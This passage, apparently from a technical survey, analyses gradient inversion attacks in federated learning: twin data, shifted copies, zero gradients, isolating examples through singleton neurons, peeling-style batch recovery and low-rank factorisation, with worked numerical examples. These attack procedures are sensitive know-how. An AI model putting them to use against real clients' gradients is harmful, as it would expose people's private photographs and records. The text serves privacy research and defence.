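Gradient matching did better with sigmoids than with LeakyReLUs, even though the LeakyReLU equations are better conditioned. Zhu and Blaschko suggest that bad conditioning forces the search to converge more precisely, because small errors in later layers become large ones in the image, but they did not test this. The condition numbers describe the linear systems that R-GAP solves, which gradient matching does not use.

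Larger models raise the same problem. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) note that recovering an image is a highly non-linear and often badly conditioned problem, even when the gradient has more entries than the image has pixels. Instead of counting parameters, they estimated how many dimensions the gradients vary in for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The estimate was lower when clients trained only small added matrices than when they trained the whole model.

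Bad conditioning may also explain some failures that look like missing information. Valadi and colleagues examined two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, for which the gradient-matching objective pointed towards the real image along most of the path from random noise. The attack still failed, and its result was only as good as its starting point. They interpret this as a sign that many inputs match the gradient about equally well. That would happen if the equations were rank-deficient, or if they had full rank but were badly conditioned.

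Their experiments on ResNet-18 show how much the counts leave out. They compared two versions with the same depth, width and capacity, one with normalisation and ReLU before each convolution and one with them after. Normalisation rescales the values in each channel, and during training it uses the mean and variance of the client's own batch. When normalisation used these batch statistics, the attack produced recognisable images only for the version with normalisation before the convolution.

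When clients instead normalised with fixed, stored averages, the other version became vulnerable too, although its layers and weights had not changed. Valadi and colleagues attribute this to the backward pass, which depends non-linearly on the unknown images when clients use batch statistics and is better conditioned when they use fixed averages.

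## Different inputs that give the same gradient

Different inputs can produce the same gradient even when every layer's equations have full rank. Those equations contain the error signal, and in some networks two different error signals, each with its own input, give the same gradient. The input's scale or position may then be undetermined. If the gradient is zero, the whole input is undetermined.

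### A dimmed copy of the image

With the logistic loss for two classes, R-GAP first obtains −μ/(1 + e^μ) from the last layer and then solves for the margin μ. As μ rises from 0, this value falls to a minimum of about −0.278 at μ ≈ 1.278, then rises towards 0. It therefore takes every value between −0.278 and 0 twice. For example, μ = 3 and μ ≈ 0.343 both give about −0.142.

Zhu and Blaschko call an input that has the second margin and the same gradient "twin data". In a ReLU or LeakyReLU network without biases, the twin is a scaled copy of the real input. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies every pre-activation by c and leaves every slope unchanged, so the margin μ becomes cμ. If the real image x has a margin of 3, the copy 0.114x has a margin of 0.343.

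Every layer's input becomes 8.75 times smaller, but dℓ/dμ, which equals −1/(1 + e^μ), goes from −0.0474 to −0.415, so every error signal becomes 8.75 times larger. Each weight's derivative is a product of an input and an error signal, or a sum of such products, so the two changes cancel and the gradient stays the same.

A tiny network confirms this. It has one hidden ReLU neuron with weights (1, 1), a last layer with weight 1, and the label 1:

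```
                           real input            twin
input                      (1, 2)                (0.114, 0.228)
hidden output and margin   3                     0.343
error signal               −0.0474               −0.415
last layer's gradient      −0.142                −0.142
first layer's gradient     (−0.0474, −0.0949)    (−0.0474, −0.0949)
```

Convolution and pooling also scale with their input, so convolutional networks can have twins too. Sigmoids do not scale, which breaks the cancellation.

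The twin is smaller than the real data, as Zhu and Blaschko describe it, only if the real margin is above 1.278. If the real margin is 0.343, the twin is 8.75 times as large as the real data, and the attacker can reject it if its pixels exceed the permitted range. At a margin of 1.278, where the network gives the correct class a probability of 78%, the two solutions coincide, so there is no twin.

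A misclassified image has no twin either. The derivative of −μ/(1 + e^μ) is

−(1 + e^μ − μe^μ)/(1 + e^μ)²

For negative μ, all three terms in the first bracket are positive, so the function is strictly decreasing. It is also positive there and negative for positive μ, so each positive value corresponds to only one margin.

The exponential loss, e^(−μ), produces pairs of margins much as the logistic loss does, but the hinge loss does not. The hinge loss is 1 − μ up to a margin of 1 and zero beyond it. Below a margin of 1, multiplying μ by the loss's derivative gives −μ, so each margin gives a different value. Above 1, the whole gradient is zero.

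### What removes the twin

If the first layer has a bias whose gradient is not zero, the server can determine the scale of the input. In the example, the bias gradient would be −0.0474 for the real input and −0.415 for the twin, so the server could tell them apart. In a convolutional layer, the server can also use the bias gradient to rule out the twin, unless the error signals sum to zero.

Data forging means replacing a training example with a different one that has the same gradient, to deny having used the original. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) states that this is impossible for single examples in a fully connected network with biases, a softmax output and ordinary labels. The proof uses the same argument as division by the bias gradient, so it needs a non-zero error signal in the first layer, a condition that the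 paper's proposition omits.

With three or more classes, there is usually no twin, even without biases. For a wrong class i, the last layer's gradient is p_i times the layer's input, where p_i is the probability of that class. A copy scaled by c has the same gradient only if its probability for every wrong class is p_i/c, so the ratio of any two wrong classes' probabilities must stay the same. That ratio is e^(a_i − a_j) for the real input and e^(c(a_i − a_j)) for the copy, where a_i and a_j are the two classes' scores for the real input. These are equal only if a_i = a_j, so a twin can exist only if the network gives all the wrong classes exactly the same score.

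Regression leaves more candidate inputs than classification because the label can be any number. Suppose a linear model without a bias predicts w · x = 3, the label is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is the prediction error times the input, which is 1 × x = x. For any non-zero α, the input αx with the label 3α − 1/α has an error of 1/α and therefore the same gradient. For example, the input x/2 with the label −0.5 has an error of 2, so its gradient is also x.

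Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the only other examples that give the same gradient in this model, or in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, are scaled copies of the true one, provided the gradient is not zero. They note that adding a bias to linear regression rules out these copies. Knowing the label also narrows the possibilities. If the label is 2, α must satisfy 3α² − 2α − 1 = 0, so α is either 1 or −1/3. If the input is an ordinary photograph, α cannot be negative, so it must be 1.

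Dixit and colleagues also show that the set of inputs that share a gradient has zero volume, so a randomly drawn input would almost never be in it. Recovery may still not be unique, because a line of candidate inputs also has zero volume.

### Gradient matching and the twin

To test whether a search can end at the twin, Zhu and Blaschko constructed a twin, added a little noise and started gradient matching from the result. The search converged to the twin instead of the real image. Both reproduce the observed gradient exactly, so the objective is zero at each and a search can stop at either.

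They suggest that twins partly explain why gradient matching is so sensitive to its starting point. In their view, starting from an image of the same class as the real one works well because the two images are usually close. Random noise tends to produce a low margin, as does the twin of a confidently classified image, so a search that starts from noise moves toward the twin.

The experiment shows that a search can converge to a twin, but it doesn't show how often a random start leads to one. Scaled twins can't explain failures in networks with sigmoids, such as the one in the original gradient-matching experiments, and they can rarely explain failures in classifiers with many classes.

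Comparing only the directions of the gradients makes the image's scale harder to recover. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, every positive multiple of the real image has a gradient in the same direction. The cosine distance is zero for all of them, so ignoring the gradient's size increases the number of candidates from two to infinitely many.

The twin offers the person in the photograph almost no protection, and Zhu and Blaschko consider recovering either image a privacy leak. An attacker who finds the twin can compute its margin, 0.343, solve for the other margin, 3, and multiply the image by 8.75 to recover the original. This also multiplies any noise left over from the search by 8.75. The attacker can usually tell which image is real because digital photographs normally use only 256 brightness levels, and most of the twin's pixels fall between them. If the client subtracts the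 average colour before training, the twin has reduced contrast instead of reduced brightness, which hides just as little.

Error measures can miss this leak. If an image's squared pixel values average 0.3, its twin at 0.114 times the brightness has a mean squared error of 0.24, or a PSNR of about 6 dB. That looks like a failed attack, although multiplying the twin's pixel values by one constant recovers the image.

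*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* cites twin data as evidence that even a large model's gradient can contain too little information to determine the input, and uses this to motivate prior knowledge about images. Twin data are a weak argument for an elaborate prior, since the attacker only has to choose between two candidates. Rank-deficient layers would support the argument better because they can leave infinitely many candidates.

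### A shifted copy of the image

Some networks give the same gradient wherever an object appears in the image. This requires that the later layers ignore position and that the convolutions use circular padding, in which a filter that passes one edge continues at the opposite edge.

For a proof in one dimension, let the input be x_0, …, x_(n−1), with indices that wrap around, so x_n = x_0. A filter computes a_p = Σ_k w_k x_(p+k) + b at every position p. The network averages σ(a_p) over all positions, and the remaining layers use only this average. Shifting the input by s places gives x′_p = x_(p−s).

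1. The pre-activations shift with the input: a′_p = a_(p−s).
2. Their average after activation does not change, so all later layers compute the same values and the same gradients.
3. The error signal at position p is σ′(a_p) times a factor that is the same everywhere, so it shifts too: δ′_p = δ_(p−s).
4. The derivative for weight k is Σ_p δ′_p x′_(p+k) = Σ_p δ_(p−s) x_(p−s+k). As p runs through all positions, so does p − s, and the sum equals the original derivative, Σ_p δ_p x_(p+k).

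A shift also leaves the bias gradient unchanged, because that gradient is the sum of the error signals. So the shifted copy, unlike the twin, still gives the same gradient as the original input when biases are added.

For example, the filter (2, −1) with circular padding turns (2, 1, 3, 5) into the pre-activations (3, −1, 1, 8), and ReLU followed by averaging gives 3. If the derivative of the loss with respect to this average is 4, the error signal is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the weight gradient is (10, 8). The shifted input (5, 2, 1, 3) gives the pre-activations (8, 3, −1, 1) and the same average. Its error signal is (1, 1, 0, 1), and its weight gradient is also (10, 8).

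Zero padding breaks the symmetry. With one zero after the last value, the averages become 3.5 for the original input and 4.25 for the shifted one, so the later layers can respond differently. Even if the derivative with respect to the average were 4 in both cases, the weight gradients would still differ, with (10, 6) for the original input and (10, 3) for the shifted one.

The proof extends to images and to several convolutional layers, because shifting a layer's input also shifts its output. With a stride above 1, the proof covers only shifts that are multiples of the combined stride. If a fully connected layer receives each position separately, shifted inputs usually give different gradients.

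Full rank does not make recovery unique, because the convolutional layer's equations depend on the positions of the error signals. Solving them with shifted error signals gives the shifted image instead of the real one.

Geiping and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, a conventional one that uses zero padding and a shift-invariant one that uses circular padding. The attack recovered a fairly good image from the conventional network, but in the image from the shift-invariant network the object was broken apart and its location could not be recovered. They conclude that zero padding is a source of privacy risk. They show one pair of pictures for this comparison and report no error values.

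The object appears broken because of both the symmetry and the iterative search. An exact solution would be a whole image, shifted and wrapped around the edges, but the search can combine parts of solutions with different shifts.

A 32 × 32 image has at most 1,024 shifted versions, and each shows the same face or document. Hiding the position therefore does little to protect a person in a photograph. It could matter more for a day's heart-rate readings, where a shift would hide the time of an episode but not the episode itself. As with twins, a readable shifted copy may count as a failure under pixel-by-pixel error measures.

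A vision transformer divides an image into patches and adds a position embedding, a set of learned numbers, to mark each patch's place. Without these embeddings or any other position information, rearranging the patches leaves the gradient unchanged, so their order can't be recovered from the gradient alone.

*APRIL* (2021) reports twin data when an attacker leaves the position embedding's gradient out of the search. In its tests on handwritten digits, twins appeared when the attack matched the gradients of 7,123,210 parameters that excluded the position embedding. They did not appear when it matched 6,533,002 parameters that included it, so the choice of gradients mattered more than their number.

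### A gradient that hides the whole input

If two inputs both have a gradient of zero, no attack can distinguish them. Geiping and colleagues point out that this can happen when a network has enough capacity to fit different examples perfectly. The gradient is zero for every example that the network predicts exactly under a squared loss, and for every example with a margin above 1 under the hinge loss. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin μ is never zero in exact arithmetic, because its magnitude, 1/(1 + e^μ), is positive for every finite μ.

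Rounding can still make the error signal zero. In single precision, this happens once the margin exceeds about 17 if the software computes the signal as the predicted probability minus 1.

With ReLU, different inputs can give the same gradient even when the network's prediction is wrong. If an input leaves every first-layer neuron inactive, that layer's gradient is zero and it outputs only zeros, so the later layers receive the same values for every such input. For example, if the first layer is a single neuron with weights (1, 1) and bias −4, the inputs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 0) all leave it inactive. If they share a label, they give the same gradient throughout the network.

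Suliman and colleagues' proposition omits the case where an input leaves every neuron in the layer inactive. This case becomes rare as layers get wider. If the biases are zero and each neuron's weights are random and symmetric around zero, a given non-zero input has a 1 in 2 chance of leaving any one neuron inactive, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving ten independent neurons all inactive.

Suliman and colleagues also searched for matching gradients by brute force, using images of four pixels and three classes. One of their models was a ReLU network with ten hidden neurons. With six brightness levels per pixel, there are 3,888 possible labelled images, and they found no match. But each search compared only one sampled example with all the others, so it could easily miss a rare match.

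An input is far better protected when it leaves all first-layer neurons inactive than when only its scale or position is ambiguous, because records of very different people can all leave those neurons inactive. The label can still leak through the last layer's bias gradient, unless the gradient is zero in every layer.

### What training changes

Training usually makes the gradients of well-fitted examples smaller. For the logistic loss, the last error signal has a size of 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Dividing by the bias gradient still works at any of these sizes if the numbers are exact, but with a fixed amount of noise, a smaller gradient gives a less accurate ratio.

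Training also makes twins more plausible. In an untrained two-class network, a correctly classified image might have a margin of 0.01, and its twin would be more than 700 times brighter, far outside the permitted range. After training, the margin might be 5, and the twin would have about 1.4% of the original brightness, which is almost black but within the range. The gradient of a trained network without biases can therefore match two admissible images.

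Experiments give mixed results on how much training protects images. Geiping and colleagues found that their attack worked equally well on LeNet before and after training. On a ResNet, training lowered the average quality of the reconstructions by about 6 dB, yet they judged the reconstructions from the trained network to look better. They also recovered recognisable photographs from a trained ResNet-152, but many objects had moved and some appeared twice. They attribute this to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of each image. The network becomes less sensitive to position, but this does not prove that an image and a shifted copy of it have exactly the same gradient.

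Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that the same attack did worse on trained networks than on untrained ones. They attribute this to different images' gradients being more similar after training. In their proposition, they count how many examples have gradients within a distance ε of one another, and treat recovery as harder when there are more. This concerns tolerance to error rather than uniqueness, since two very close gradients can still identify different images.

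Suliman and colleagues give more direct evidence that small gradients are easier to confuse. They replaced one example in a batch and measured how much the model's update changed. The update changed less when the network already had a low loss on the original example, because it was easy to find a substitute with a similarly small gradient. In bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, the change was sometimes no larger than the difference from repeating the same calculation on different hardware. In those cases, a server could not reliably have told the gradients apart, even though they were different.

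*CENSOR* (2025) tested five attacks and found that most succeeded only early in training. One attack, which uses an image generator, kept producing high-quality images later. Guo and colleagues found that this attack returns images with similar content instead of the originals, so the quality of its images is not evidence that the gradient still determines the original image.

A diagnostic by Valadi and colleagues can help researchers tell whether an attack failed because the gradient lacks information or because the search went wrong. It follows a straight path from noise to the real image and checks at each step whether moving along the path improves the gradient-matching objective more than moving in random directions. This takes about 4,000 passes through the network, compared with roughly 10,000 iterations for one full attack. Because the path leads only to the real image, the diagnostic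 would not reveal another input with the same gradient, such as a shifted copy.

An active server can undo much of the protection that training provides. Geiping and colleagues swapped two rows of a trained classifier's last layer, which made the network confuse two classes. Images of those classes then produced larger gradients, and the reconstructions improved. In a two-class network with a single output and no biases, reversing the signs of the last layer's weights would also turn a margin of 3 into −3, which has no twin.

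## Separating a batch when some neurons respond to a single example

When a client computes its gradient on several examples, dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient usually gives a mixture of the examples. But in a ReLU layer, some neurons may respond to only one example, and at those neurons the division still recovers that example exactly. The server can then subtract that example's contribution from the gradient, which may let it recover others.

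### How a batch mixes its examples

Suppose a batch contains B examples, x_1 to x_B, and let δ_ij be the error signal of example i at neuron j. The client averages over the batch, so neuron j's weight gradient is (1/B) Σ_i δ_ij x_i and its bias gradient is (1/B) Σ_i δ_ij. Dividing the first by the second gives

Σ_i λ_ij x_i  with  λ_ij = δ_ij / Σ_k δ_kj

As Bouros and Liavas prove, these coefficients sum to one. Some are negative if the error signals differ in sign. For a batch of (2, 1) and (4, 5), two different pairs of error signals give these results (the gradients are doubled to remove the factor 1/2):

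```
error signals    weight gradient    bias gradient    ratio       coefficients
0.3 and  0.1     (1.0,  0.8)        0.4              (2.5,  2)   0.75 and  0.25
0.3 and −0.1     (0.2, −0.2)        0.2              (1,   −1)   1.5  and −0.5
```

The first ratio lies between the two examples. If the examples were photographs, it would look like a double exposure, but in a table of records it could easily pass for a real row. The second ratio lies outside the two examples, and an attacker who knows that the data are never negative can reject it.

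Sometimes no method can separate the examples. Suppose the network has one hidden ReLU neuron with weights (1, 1), a last layer with weight 1, and half the squared error as its loss. The outputs for the two examples are 3 and 9. If their labels are 2.7 and 8.9, the error signals are 0.3 and 0.1, as in the first row. A batch of (3, 0) and (1, 8) with the same labels gives the same outputs and error signals, and 0.3 × (3, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 8) is again (1.0, 0.8). The two batches therefore have the same gradient in every layer.

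In a two-layer network with one output, this ambiguity arises whenever two examples activate the same neurons and some change to the input affects none of the pre-activations. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis* that unique recovery is impossible for batches inside a region they call the secure boundary. They propose enlarging this region by reducing exclusivity, the extent to which neurons respond to only one example.

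### Singleton neurons and the convex hull

Suppose the network also has a hidden neuron with weights (1, −1). Its pre-activation is 1 for (2, 1) and −1 for (4, 5), so ReLU passes only the first example, which makes this a singleton neuron. The second example's error signal is zero there, so dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives exactly (2, 1). LeakyReLU and the sigmoid never have a slope of zero, so they don't produce singleton neurons.

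*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* points out that this already happens in ordinary training. In networks that begin with a fully connected layer, even the gradient of a large batch can contain individual examples, which a passive server can recover by division. The server can recover fewer examples this way as batches grow.

A neuron's weights and bias define a hyperplane that separates inputs that activate the neuron from inputs that don't. The neuron isolates an example when that example is on the active side and all the others are on the inactive side. This is possible only if the example is a vertex of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every example. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points, and the vertices are its corners.

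Suppose an example is a weighted average of the others, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Its pre-activation at a neuron is then the same weighted average of their pre-activations. If none of the others activates the neuron, this average can't be positive, so the neuron can't respond to that example alone.

Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, use this fact to bound every attack that relies only on isolating examples. For n random examples with d features each, the expected number of vertices grows no faster than

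- n^((d−1)/(d+1)) if the examples are uniform in a ball
- (log n)^(d−1) if they are uniform in a cube
- (log n)^((d−1)/2) if they follow a standard normal distribution

When the examples have two features and are drawn from a ball, the first rate is the cube root of n, so a batch eight times as large has only about twice as many vertices. For any fixed number of features, the fraction of examples that an attack can isolate tends to zero as the batch grows.

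The bound matters for tables with few columns but hardly restricts attacks on photographs. In d dimensions, if a set has at most d + 1 points in general position, all of them are vertices of its convex hull. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a suitable hyperplane could normally isolate any image in a batch of 128. Diana and colleagues suggest that real images lie near lower-dimensional surfaces, which could reduce the number of vertices. But this depends on the surface's shape, since a circle is one-dimensional and every point on it is a vertex of the hull.

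For photographs, the network limits recovery in practice. A passive server can use only the hyperplanes that the current weights define, and many images may have no neuron that responds to them alone.

### Recovering an example and subtracting it

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, overcome both limits by reusing the gradient after each recovery. They took the idea from Luby transform codes, which protect messages against loss by sending combinations of their bits. A receiver reads any combination that contains only one unknown bit, removes that bit from the other combinations and repeats. Here the examples correspond to the bits and the neurons to the combinations.

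The server needs the batch size and a network whose first layer is fully connected with ReLU. It proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every neuron and merges identical results into one candidate.
2. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the model and computes, for every possible label, the error signals at the neurons that produced the candidate.
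3. It divides these error signals by B and compares them with the observed bias gradients. A real example matches when paired with its true label, while a mixture should not match with any label.
4. It computes the gradient of the accepted examples, again with the factor 1/B, and subtracts it from the observed gradient.
5. It repeats the procedure on what is left until no new candidate passes the test.

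A batch of three examples, P = (3, 0), Q = (1, 2) and R = (0, 3), shows how this works. Q lies on the line between P and R, so no neuron can isolate it in the original batch. The first layer has three neurons with these pre-activations:

```
            weights     bias     P     Q     R
neuron 1    (1,  0)      −2      1    −1    −2
neuron 2    (1, −1)       2      5     1    −1
neuron 3    (1,  1)      −2      1     1     1
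```

The last layer has weights (1, −1, 1) and bias 1, which gives scores of −2 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. Their labels are 1, 0 and 0. The loss is half the squared error instead of cross-entropy, to keep the numbers whole. The last error signal is therefore the score minus the label, which is −3 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. The table shows each neuron's weight gradient divided by its bias gradient, with both multiplied by three to undo the averaging.

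```
            at the start             after subtracting P          after subtracting Q
neuron 1    (−9, 0) ÷ −3 = (3, 0)    nothing left                 nothing left
neuron 2    (8, −2) ÷ 2 = (4, −1)    (−1, −2) ÷ −1 = (1, 2)       nothing left
neuron 3    (−8, 8) ÷ 0              (1, 8) ÷ 3 = (0.33, 2.67)    (0, 6) ÷ 2 = (0, 3)
```

The server starts with two candidates, because the error signals at neuron 3 cancel and leave no candidate there. The candidate (3, 0) has a score of −2, so neuron 1's bias gradient should be −2 if the label is 0 and −3 if it is 1. The observed value is −3, so the server accepts the example with label 1. The candidate (4, −1) has a score of −3, so neuron 2's bias gradient should be 3 or 4, depending on the label. The observed value is 2, so the server rejects the candidate.

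After the server subtracts P, only Q remains at neuron 2, and it passes the same test with label 0. The other candidate, (0.33, 2.67), would give neuron 3 a bias gradient of 2 or 1 instead of the observed 3. Subtracting Q leaves only R at neuron 3. Q was originally between the other two examples, but removing P made it an endpoint, which is why the convex-hull bound doesn't limit this method.

The procedure stops when every neuron with a non-zero remaining bias gradient responds to at least two unrecovered examples. The gradient may still determine those examples, because the remaining mixtures are equations that low-rank methods can use to solve for several examples together.

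### Certifying a recovery

The test in the third step matters because subtracting a mixture by mistake would corrupt all later recoveries. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi prove that if the weights come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one only the true label fits a real example. They also argue that no label will fit a mixture, but their proposition does not cover mixtures.

The test also requires a limited set of possible labels. In the earlier network with one output, the mixture (2.5, 2) has a score of 4.5, and the doubled bias gradient is 0.4. If labels can be any number, the label 4.1 fits perfectly. More neurons would not help if the same two examples activate them all, because in a two-layer network with one output they all give the same mixture, which fits the same false label.

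In *No More Guessing*, Diana and colleagues certify recoveries without knowing the labels, but their test requires an active server and at least two rounds. The server chooses weights so that the neurons' boundaries cut the input space into parallel slices. It compares neighbouring neurons to obtain a weighted sum of the examples in each slice. In the next round, it divides the slice further and draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes the coefficients of the sum.

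Suppose a slice contains two examples, u and w, and the first round gives 2u + w. If the new boundary separates them, the second round might give 3u and −w. The test succeeds because 2u + w is a combination of these two vectors. If both examples are still in the same smaller slice, the second round gives a single vector, such as 3u − w. Since 2u + w is not a multiple of it, the test fails and the server has to divide the slice again.

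Diana and colleagues prove that if the test succeeds, then with probability one every smaller slice contains at most one example. Their proposition instead states a limit on the total number of examples in the original slice, which is not equivalent, but their proof establishes the correct condition.

The proof assumes that the examples in a slice are linearly independent. That assumption fails if a slice contains more records than the table has columns, which is a real possibility for narrow tables such as the housing data in the experiments, with 18 input features. When the test succeeds, the server also recovers the label. With a squared loss, only one label value fits, even in regression.

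On 2,048 census records, this attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and verified them all in the twelfth. Also on 2,048 census records, the same group's 2025 attack had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones after four rounds, and the attacker could not tell which were correct. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's active attack needs only one round and recovers more than 90% of batches of several hundred examples on many data sets.

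### How much a passive server recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested recovery by a passive server, using a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons, random weights and zero biases. The table gives the average share of the batch that the server recovered from one gradient.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
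| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |

In their abstract, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite only the ImageNet result, which they give as 94–100% recovery for batches of up to 128. In the introduction they give the same range for image benchmarks in general, but only two of the seven image sets reach 94% at a batch size of 128. The abstract also refers to an honestly trained network, but the passive tests used randomly initialised weights. The results therefore describe the first round of training, and the recovery rate could be different later.

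Recovery falls sharply as the batch grows from 64 to 256 examples because each subtraction has to expose another example for the process to continue. Near the threshold, small differences between batches can determine whether it stalls. This may explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 128, since the two datasets contain similar photographs and their results are close at the other two batch sizes.

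A random network can have singleton neurons even for a large batch because the examples in a batch resemble one another. A neuron whose weights align with the average image responds to almost all of them, while one whose weights point the other way responds only to images that differ strongly from the average. If each example instead activated each neuron independently with probability 1/2, the chance that exactly one of 100 examples activated a given neuron would be about 10⁻²⁸.

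Recovery probably works less well on handwritten digits because the images have less in common. Their strokes fall in different places on a black background, so the average image has less influence on which neurons respond, and fewer neurons respond to just one or two examples.

By the same mechanism, the server first recovers the examples that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi score as atypical, meaning those that activate neurons few other examples activate. In a batch of 256 with 1,024 neurons, the server recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive passes and then stalled at 61 (24% of the batch), whereas without subtraction it would have stopped at 17.

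The atypical ImageNet photographs were visibly darker. Dark photographs are probably atypical because their few bright areas form an unusual pattern. Darkness alone can't be the cause, because the biases were zero and dimming an image therefore doesn't change which neurons it activates.

### Batches in convolutional networks

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi do not cover networks that begin with a convolution, leaving them to future work. A fully connected ReLU layer later in such a network can still have singleton neurons, but, as *ARES* notes, these neurons reveal only the layer's input, not the image.

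Eltaras and colleagues instead use the last layer of the classifier, which has one output per class. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so every example normally contributes to every output's gradient. They assume that each output's gradient still comes mostly from one example, because batches usually contain far fewer examples than there are classes. The server divides each class's weight gradient by its bias gradient and treats the result as the features of one image.

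The method then works back to the image using only weight constraints, because the convolutional layers' weight gradients are sums over the whole batch and give no equations for a single image. It therefore excludes ReLU, as does the hybrid for larger images.

How good the assumption is depends on the labels and predictions. Take 100 classes, four examples with different labels, and a network that gives every class a probability of 0.01. At the output for the first example's class, the error signals are 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 for that example and 0.01 for each of the others, and their sum is −0.96. The coefficients are

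−0.99 / −0.96 ≈ 1.03  and  0.01 / −0.96 ≈ −0.01

The result is close to the first example's features, with a small negative contribution from the other three. At the outputs for the 96 classes absent from the batch, all four error signals are 0.01, so the division gives the average of the four examples' features.

Larger batches increase the distortion. With 48 different labels, the coefficients are about 1.90 for the main example and −0.02 for each of the other 47. If two of the four examples share a label, each has a coefficient of about 0.51 at that class's output, so the server gets roughly their average.

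Eltaras and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They give counts of recovered images and show pictures, but report no error values for these batches. The last column below gives the average number of images whose label no other image in the batch would share if the client drew labels at random from 100 equally common classes. For a batch of B images, this is B × 0.99^(B−1).

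| Batch size | Images recovered | Images expected to have a unique label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 24 | 23.4 |
| 48 | 32 | 29.9 |

The two columns are close, so shared labels could account for nearly all the failures.

If the predictions are uniform, a small change to the original method makes recovery exact for examples with unique labels. The server takes the gradients for the example's class and subtracts those for a class absent from the batch. The other examples' contributions cancel, and dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives the example's features. The original method can therefore be approximate even when the gradients contain enough information for exact recovery.

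The assumption that one example dominates can fail as the network trains. If the example the server is trying to recover has a probability of 0.99 for its correct class, its error signal at that output is −0.01. An example from another class with a probability of 0.01 at the same output has an equally large error signal, +0.01. If these are the only two examples in the batch, the bias gradient at that output is zero and the server can't divide by it.

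## Recovering a whole batch from the algebra of its gradient

A server can sometimes recover a whole batch even when every neuron responds to several examples. The weight gradient of a fully connected layer is the product of two unknown matrices, one of error signals and one of data. The product alone never determines these matrices, so each method adds an assumption to pin them down.

### One gradient, many factorisations

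Let D hold the error signals, with one row per neuron and one column per example, and let X hold the examples, one per row. For a batch of B examples, the weight gradient is

G = (1/B) D X

Every row of G is a combination of the same B examples, so the rank of G is at most B. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs has about three million weight derivatives, but for a batch of 20 their matrix has rank at most 20. If the examples are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others) and so are the columns of D, the rank is exactly B, and the server can find the batch size by computing the rank of G.

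For any invertible B × B matrix M, the product DX equals (DM)(M⁻¹X), so DM and M⁻¹X are equally good factors. In the following example, M has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so M⁻¹X replaces the second training input with the second minus the first. The gradients here and below are multiplied by B to keep the numbers whole.

```
            real batch             alternative
examples    (2, 1) and (4, 5)      (2, 1) and (2, 4)

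            error signals          error signals       weight gradient
neuron 1    1 and 1                2 and 1             (6,  6)
neuron 2    1 and 0                1 and 0             (2,  1)
neuron 3    0 and 2                2 and 2             (8, 10)
```

The bias gradient rules out this alternative, because it is the sum of each row of error signals, which is (2, 1, 2) for the real batch and (3, 1, 4) for the other. But it can't rule out a matrix M whose rows each sum to one. For example, the batch (2, 1) and (6, 9), with the error signals (1.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 1), matches both gradients. The weight gradient leaves all B² entries of M free and the bias gradient fixes only B of them, so a batch of 20 still has 380 free numbers.

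The real error signals contain two zeros, while each alternative has only one.

### Using the zeros that ReLU leaves

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference in an attack by a passive server. In an untrained network, ReLU sets about half of the error signals to zero. A mixture of several columns of D has far fewer zeros than a real column, so the server searches for the factorisation with the most zeros.

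Singleton neurons are not necessary. For each example, the server instead needs B − 1 neurons that do not respond to it. Here is a batch of three in which every neuron responds to two examples, so division never isolates one:

```
            error signals    weight gradient    bias gradient
neuron 1    0, 1, 1          (1, 1, 2)          2
neuron 2    0, 1, 2          (2, 1, 3)          3
neuron 3    1, 0, 1          (2, 1, 1)          2
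neuron 4    2, 0, 1          (3, 2, 1)          3
neuron 5    1, 1, 0          (1, 2, 1)          2
neuron 6    1, 2, 0          (1, 3, 2)          3
```

The server receives only the last two columns. Neurons 1 and 2 have zero error signals for the first example, so their weight gradients lie in the plane spanned by the other two examples. The direction perpendicular to that plane is (1, 1, −1). Its dot products with the six weight gradients are (0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 2), which is twice the first column of error signals.

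Neurons 3 and 4 give the direction (1, −1, −1) in the same way, and neurons 5 and 6 give (1, −1, 1). The server then scales the three directions so that the error signals at each neuron add up to its bias gradient, which requires the factors ½, −½ and ½. Inverting the matrix with these scaled directions as columns gives the examples (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

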